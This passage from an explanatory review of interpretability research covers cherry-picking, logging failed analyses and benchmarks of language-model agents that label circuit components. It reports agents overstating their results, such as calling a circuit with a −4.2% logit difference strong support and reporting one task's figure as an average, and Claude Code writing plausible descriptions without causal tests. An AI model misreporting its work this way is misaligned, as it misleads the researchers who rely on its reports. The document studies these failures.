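A failure could be as minor as a missing package, and the scoring rule makes failures likely. Suppose a sound project faces eight checks, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing in each run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure over three runs is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71%. The ten-attempt calculation works the same way, except that it gives a research group's chance of at least one success.

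Three of the researchers also checked the projects by hand, using the same checklists, and found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the researchers had missed, although some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist, for example about when repeated code is redundant. The researchers gave the evaluator's judgements an average rating above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. Only one person reviewed each project, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

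In one report, the agent said that its results strongly supported its explanation of the IOI task, even though the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that it slightly preferred the wrong name. In a study of how models recognise unanswerable questions, ablating the agent's proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which should have been a negative result. In a third project, on multilingual instructions, a person noticed that the agent had reported a neuron's effect as +0.13, a figure that came from a single translation task rather than the average over the full task.

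The human-written repositories had problems too. One, for a paper on erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for the probing experiments and the tests against attacks. The paper's results may still be right, but nobody can check them from the repository.

An audit like this covers only the work that researchers release, so a group could abandon nine analyses, publish the tenth with error-free code, and still pass.

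### Cherry-picking and existence proofs

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". It argues that many papers showcase a few very successful uses of a method, often on toy models, and that this shows only how well the method works at its best. It also warns that the field may come to favour methods that can't explain complex processes, because the hard cases never count against them. It recommends that researchers not limit themselves to circuits that are especially easy to interpret. The survey accepts that a showcase can illustrate a method or offer a specific insight.

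Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample" but defend them as "existence proofs", evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They suspect that similar mechanisms exist elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

This is a good defence of a claim like "Claude planned its rhyme in the carrot poem", because the interventions support that claim however many other poems the researchers set aside. It doesn't support the claim that Claude usually plans its rhymes, or that the method would explain a behaviour picked at random. The survey's criticism of those broader claims is right, and more hand-picked successes wouldn't answer it.

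Selection during the analysis can also undermine a claim about a single case. If a researcher tries 20 interventions, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work by accident, at least one will seem to work 64% of the time. Fixing the labels before measuring any effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did, reduces this risk. Reporting every intervention, including the ones that did nothing, reduces it further.

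The success rate matters most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their present methods found no problem, this would be only modest evidence that a model isn't dangerous. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and the method finds such problems with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the remaining chance of a problem is

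$$\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

This is 43% when $d = 0.25$, so the search has barely changed anything, but 9% when $d = 0.9$. We can't tell from a collection of successful case studies which of these is closer to the truth.

### Reporting the failed attempts

The simplest remedy is for researchers to log every behaviour they consider and how far they get with each one. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage reached | Behaviours |
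|---|---|
| Considered | 40 |
| The model does the task reliably | 24 |
| Circuit discovery finds a stable subgraph | 12 |
| The researchers can label the main components | 6 |
| The explanation passes its tests | 3 |

This group could truthfully report a success rate of 7.5%, 12.5%, 25% or 50%, depending on which stage it counts from. Counting from the 12 stable subgraphs shows how well manual analysis works. To judge how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain, a reader would need to count from the 40 and know how the group came up with them.

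The group also needs to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. Otherwise it is easy to call an abandoned analysis "exploration" and leave it out. One possible rule is to count any behaviour that someone spends more than an hour analysing after circuit discovery finishes.

To estimate how often a method works on ordinary text, researchers could draw 20 prompts at random from a named dataset, spend a fixed time on each and report all 20 results. They could still publish hand-picked cases alongside these. Patel and colleagues came fairly close to this procedure, but the graphs they reviewed had been selected partly by an automatic rating.

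Researchers could report how often each labeled component fits its description, both on the task and on general text. A reader who sees "previous-token head, 42% on general text" knows roughly how far to trust the label. When many heads share a label, results for each head are better than an average, which can hide heads that don't fit.

Bai and colleagues recommend that researchers release a plan along with the report, code and data. Comparing the plan with the code can show when someone has quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave better results. This works only if the researchers write the plan first. The human-written repositories often had no plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted one from the finished paper, which would already reflect any change of method. They also recommend error bars or statistical tests on the main results, whose absence was the most common consistency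 failure in their sample.

A log should also record why each failed analysis stopped. A graph full of error nodes suggests a weakness in the transcoder, whereas a stable circuit that nobody can label suggests a limit of manual analysis. If the researchers ran out of time, the failure is little evidence of either.

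## Handing the analysis to language-model agents

To label the parts of a circuit, someone has to run an experiment, read the result, choose the next experiment and repeat this for every component. Researchers have begun to give this work to agents, which are language models that can call tools and act on the results. An agent can analyse a component for less than a dollar, but it is hard to find out whether its labels are right, and whether it tested them or only wrote something plausible.

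### An agent that chooses its own experiments

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It starts with an already discovered circuit and 20 prompts for the task, and analyses one component at a time. Its tools show attention patterns, apply the logit lens to a component's output, patch activations between two prompts, and list the tokens in a prompt with their positions. The agent can also use its own prompts.

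It starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses that could explain them, and picks experiments to tell them apart, giving a reason for each. It decides when to stop, then writes a final description of the component. Claude then sorts the components into groups by reading these descriptions, without running more experiments.

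Some of the agent's experiments sensibly checked how widely a label applies. On the IOI task, it wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether one head responded only to giving. It also replaced the people with a company and its client.

The researchers ran the agent on six published circuits of 8 to 64 components each, and it analysed every component three times. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. For comparison, they gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments in a single prompt and asked for a description. This version couldn't run follow-up experiments, but it did about as well as the agent.

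The scoring may partly explain the tie. GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit, and the match counted as correct if the component belonged to the group with that description. The greater-than circuit has only two groups, so a random choice would be right half the time. A vague description can also match the same group as a precise one. The paper points out that this kind of scoring gives no credit for how the system reached its answer, so an agent that had ruled out several alternatives would score no better than one that guessed correctly.

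### Checking whether the model already knew the answer

Claude could recite the IOI circuit without running any experiments. When the researchers asked what it knew, it listed the same name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads as Wang and colleagues. Its list of duplicate-token heads was also correct, except that it wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2.

This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use Wang and colleagues' terms. Its answers also weren't perfect, although it had effectively seen the published ones. For the entity-tracking circuit, Claude didn't say it knew the published results, but it could still guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

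To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers gradually replaced its experimental results with noise. For the logit lens, for example, they shuffled which token got which probability, and then blended the real and shuffled results:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{original} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled}$$

As an invented example, suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and the shuffle moves that value to "table". If we ignore the small values for other tokens, Claude would see the following.

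| $\alpha$ | "Mary" | "table" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Both the agent and the single-prompt version got much worse when the noise level $\alpha$ rose above 0.7. Noise wouldn't matter if Claude were reciting the published circuit, so both versions were using the experimental results.

Below 0.7, their accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have been filling the gaps from memory. It may also have recognized the pattern despite the noise, because if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the right name keeps appearing near the top while the wrong token changes. The test also can't show whether Claude's memory helped it interpret good results, since a model could use what it remembers only when the data roughly agree.

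A more direct test would be to mislabel the data. The agent is told which layer and head it is analysing, so a researcher could give it the results for head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, and label them as results for head 9.9, a name mover. An agent relying on the results would describe a head that steers attention, while one relying on memory would describe a name mover.

### Swapping heads to check the groups

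Published labels are sometimes wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore applies its weight-swapping test, described earlier for published groups, to Claude's groups as well. In this test, the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$d(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

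JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the model's next-token predictions before and after swapping two heads' query-key (QK) or output-value (OV) weights. The researchers measured every pair on 40 prompts. The table gives the resulting silhouette scores, which are higher when the heads in a group are more alike.

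| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single prompt, average | Single prompt, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

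The average scores of Claude's groups were close to zero on most circuits, which is better than random grouping but usually worse than the published groups. Results varied a lot from run to run. The researchers suggest using the test to choose the best of several runs, since it doesn't require a published answer. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On the Pythia circuit, the correlation was only 0.03.

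The best-run scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of 15 attempts. A researcher who picks a run this way should measure it again on new prompts. The test also does not score the descriptions, so an agent could sort every head into the right group and still be wrong about what each group does.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues reduced the memorisation problem by testing agents on small transformers built from known programs, like the one that computes a running fraction. Their benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components. They left out two IOI tasks because a language model might remember the answer. Each component has a written description and one of five role tags:

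- An indicator detects a property of a single token.
- A mapper transforms a single value, for example by looking it up in a table.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.
- An aggregator summarises several positions, for example by counting.
- A router copies information from one position to another.

Their agent, HyVE, follows a fixed procedure for each component.

1. It plans what to observe, writes Python code to do it, and summarises the results. It can't intervene on the model at this stage.
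2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It plans an intervention to test the hypothesis, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions say to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it returns to step 2. It can try up to three hypotheses.

HyVE receives the list of tags only after it has analysed all the components. It then tags and describes each component and infers what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues tried it with four language models.

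| Model | Tags correct | Description score | Tasks correct | Code that ran | Cost for 84 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $34 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | About 10 GPU-hours |

The description score is 1 for a correct description and 0.5 for a partly correct one. Two language models judged each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark. These marks agreed well with human ratings on a sample. The three commercial models cost between 21 and 91 cents per component.

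The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP layers are mappers and 32 of the 43 attention heads are aggregators. Tagging every MLP layer as a mapper and every head as an aggregator would therefore be right 64% of the time, with no experiments. The best model scored 15 percentage points above this baseline, and Qwen scored only three points above it. The description scores are more informative, and none of them was above 0.59.

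The task scores also may not reflect how well an agent understood the circuit, because HyVE is given examples of the model's inputs and outputs. In one task, the input (2, 4, 6) gives (6, 12, 18). With a few more examples of different lengths, a reader could work out that the model multiplies each number by the length of the list. HyVE's instructions are to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms. Studying the circuit did help, though, since Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 69% without the validation step and to 73% without the observation step.

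### Plausible hypotheses and weak experiments

To see where the agents went wrong, Khan and colleagues rated their work on 17 components by hand. The three commercial models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, scoring 1.94 out of 2. The models scored lower on whether their planned experiments would test the hypothesis, with GPT-5.4 at 1.71, Gemini at 1.41 and Claude at 1.24. The two raters agreed only modestly about the plans, so this ranking is not very reliable.

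One weak plan concerned the head that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens. The agent claimed that the head attends mostly to the "x" tokens, although it attends evenly to all the tokens so far. The agent planned to test its description by ablating the head and checking whether the damage varied with the fraction. This could show that the head matters for the task, but the result would probably be the same whether or not the head attends evenly, so the agent could wrongly treat a partly incorrect description as confirmed.

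GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed, so it left more components unresolved than the other two commercial models. Common errors across the models included mixing up array dimensions, misusing the analysis library and forgetting to allow for the start marker when counting positions.

If all three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and bases the component's description on it. An untested guess can therefore read just like a tested result, so a report should mark the components for which no hypothesis passed.

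A general coding agent did even less testing. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same information as HyVE but no set procedure, and ran both with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 tasks. Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the model, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Yet both agents described the task correctly about 77% of the time, so someone who read only the final descriptions couldn't tell that Claude Code had skipped the causal tests in more than half the cases.

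### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark circuits are small and tidy, with an average of about two components each. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses for sums such as "A+B+C=". They chose ten components:

- Five attention heads carry the three numbers to the final token, and two of these are backups.
- One MLP layer helps with the calculation but doesn't write the answer directly.
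- Two more MLP layers and two late heads seem to contain the answer but make almost no difference when removed.

They included the last four to test whether the agents would be fooled. For example, the logit lens shows the right answer among the top five tokens for MLP layer 31 on 57% of prompts, but removing that layer only lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
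|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often treated readable information as if the model relied on it. Gemini had been the best at identifying tasks in the benchmark, so success on small artificial circuits may not predict success on a real one. The sample was small, though, with ten components from one circuit.

The procedure worked as intended when Claude analyzed head 16.1. Claude first proposed that this was the main head carrying the third number, but rejected the idea because removing the head had no effect on accuracy. It then proposed that 16.1 was a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. Removing all three heads reduced accuracy significantly more than removing only the other two. Claude could not have learned this from the attention pattern alone, because the head attends mostly to the third number whether it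 is the main head or a backup.

The original work on this circuit didn't give a role for each component, so Khan and colleagues worked out the reference answers through their own interventions. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions against those answers. The original work came out after the reported end of the models' training data, so the models were less likely to be reproducing it from memory.

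### Grouping neurons by what they respond to and promote

In attribution graphs, the slow step is manually grouping features into supernodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates this step for graphs of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Analysts usually read the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, but these mainly show the text around the token where the neuron activates. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

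For each neuron and prompt, they instead used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Two neurons belong in the same group if they respond to the same tokens and push the output in the same direction. If $a$ is the similarity of their inputs and $b$ the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

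$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, an ordinary average would be 0.5, but $s$ is only 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and another suppresses it, $b$ is zero and so is $s$, even if both respond to "Dallas". This helps keep neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. ADAG averages these values over the prompts and divides the neurons into groups. The researcher still chooses the number of groups, which was 64 for a set of questions about capitals.

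Language models then write several descriptions of each group. To score a description, another language model uses it to predict how strongly the group responds to each token, or how the group affects each possible answer. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual values, and ADAG keeps the description with the highest score.

ADAG's descriptions of what the neurons respond to averaged 0.77 on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt, compared with 0.78 for an expert's. Its descriptions of what the neurons promote scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts, which probably explains some of its advantage.

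When Arora and colleagues ran the whole pipeline on the Dallas prompt, some of the automatic groups had the effects their labels suggested. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made Llama answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. These results fit the two-step account people had already found. Most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers when switched off alone, so a sensible label doesn't show that a group matters. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect how often Llama gives harmful medical advice.

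### Cheap labels for a thousand graphs

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method on features in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. The method ignores where each feature is in the model and how the features are connected. It costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

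They tested the method on 100 questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about other countries. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and the graph for the third contained none. Suppressing the group generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely.

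This success may not carry over to other subjects. The instructions to GPT-5 mini include advice suited to these questions, such as preferring the label "say California" to "say a place" and leaning towards keeping groups for neighbouring states. When Patel and colleagues tried the method on about 200 addition problems, it mostly produced labels for digits, plus signs and numbers in general. A language model sorted the 1,885 labels and classed only 12 as naming a step in the arithmetic. Nothing in the results resembled the separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

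Standard automatic scores didn't reveal the problem. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and picks which of ten features belongs to the group. On a sample of the addition graphs, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the groups were coherent even though they were uninformative. On 15 other graphs, the automatic groups scored 81% on this test when GPT-5 mini saw only the top 50 features, while groups made by people scored 67%. A person may reasonably group features that look different but play the same part, so the higher score doesn't make GPT-5 mini a better analyst.

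How well this works also depends on whether the circuit uses features or neurons. On the questions about capitals, GPT-5 mini put 60% of the features into groups but only 22% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons.

The low cost makes it possible to look through many more graphs than a person could. At five cents each, labelling the 1,000 Wikipedia graphs mentioned earlier would cost about $50, not counting the cost of running the model that rated them. Besides the river example, that search found a graph for a prompt about an Academy Award, in which separate groups promoted categories such as animation and documentary at the same time. The graph suggests that Gemma processes several categories in parallel, but testing this would require intervening on those groups.

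### Dividing the work

Agents are already useful for work that is repetitive and easy to check. They can collect attention patterns for every component, suggest rival hypotheses, write new prompts, draft the intervention code and make a first grouping of features. They can also search a large set of graphs for a few worth studying closely. Khan and colleagues likewise see the immediate value of agents in assisting researchers, and warn against accepting a plausible explanation that hasn't passed a causal test.

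A person still needs to choose the behaviour to study. HyVE and the Claude Opus 4.1 agent also start with an existing circuit, so a person should check that circuit before handing it over. After that, a person's time is probably best spent reading the planned experiments and asking, for each one, what result would have proved the label wrong and whether an obvious alternative predicts the same result. At five minutes per component, this would take a little over two hours for a 26-head circuit. The person should also rerun the interventions behind the most important labels, and pay special attention to components that the agent explained mainly with the logit lens.

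The researcher can also test the agent by including a few heads from outside the circuit without telling it. If it assigns roles to these heads as confidently as to the others, its labels for the real circuit deserve little trust. For a well-known circuit such as IOI, the researcher should first ask the model to describe the circuit before showing it any data, since good results may come from its training data and not carry over to an unpublished circuit.

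Whoever runs the agent should keep and share these records:

- every hypothesis, including those the agent rejected or never resolved;
- each planned experiment and its predicted result, saved before the code runs;
- the code, raw results and error messages, including those from failed attempts;
- the intervention that supports each label, or a note that there isn't one;
- the model version, the instructions, the number of runs and how the researcher chose which run to report.

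With these records, a reader can tell a tested label from a guess. The error rates above come from particular models, and the stronger models released since then may well write code that fails less often. A reader would still need the records to know whether those models had tested their explanations.
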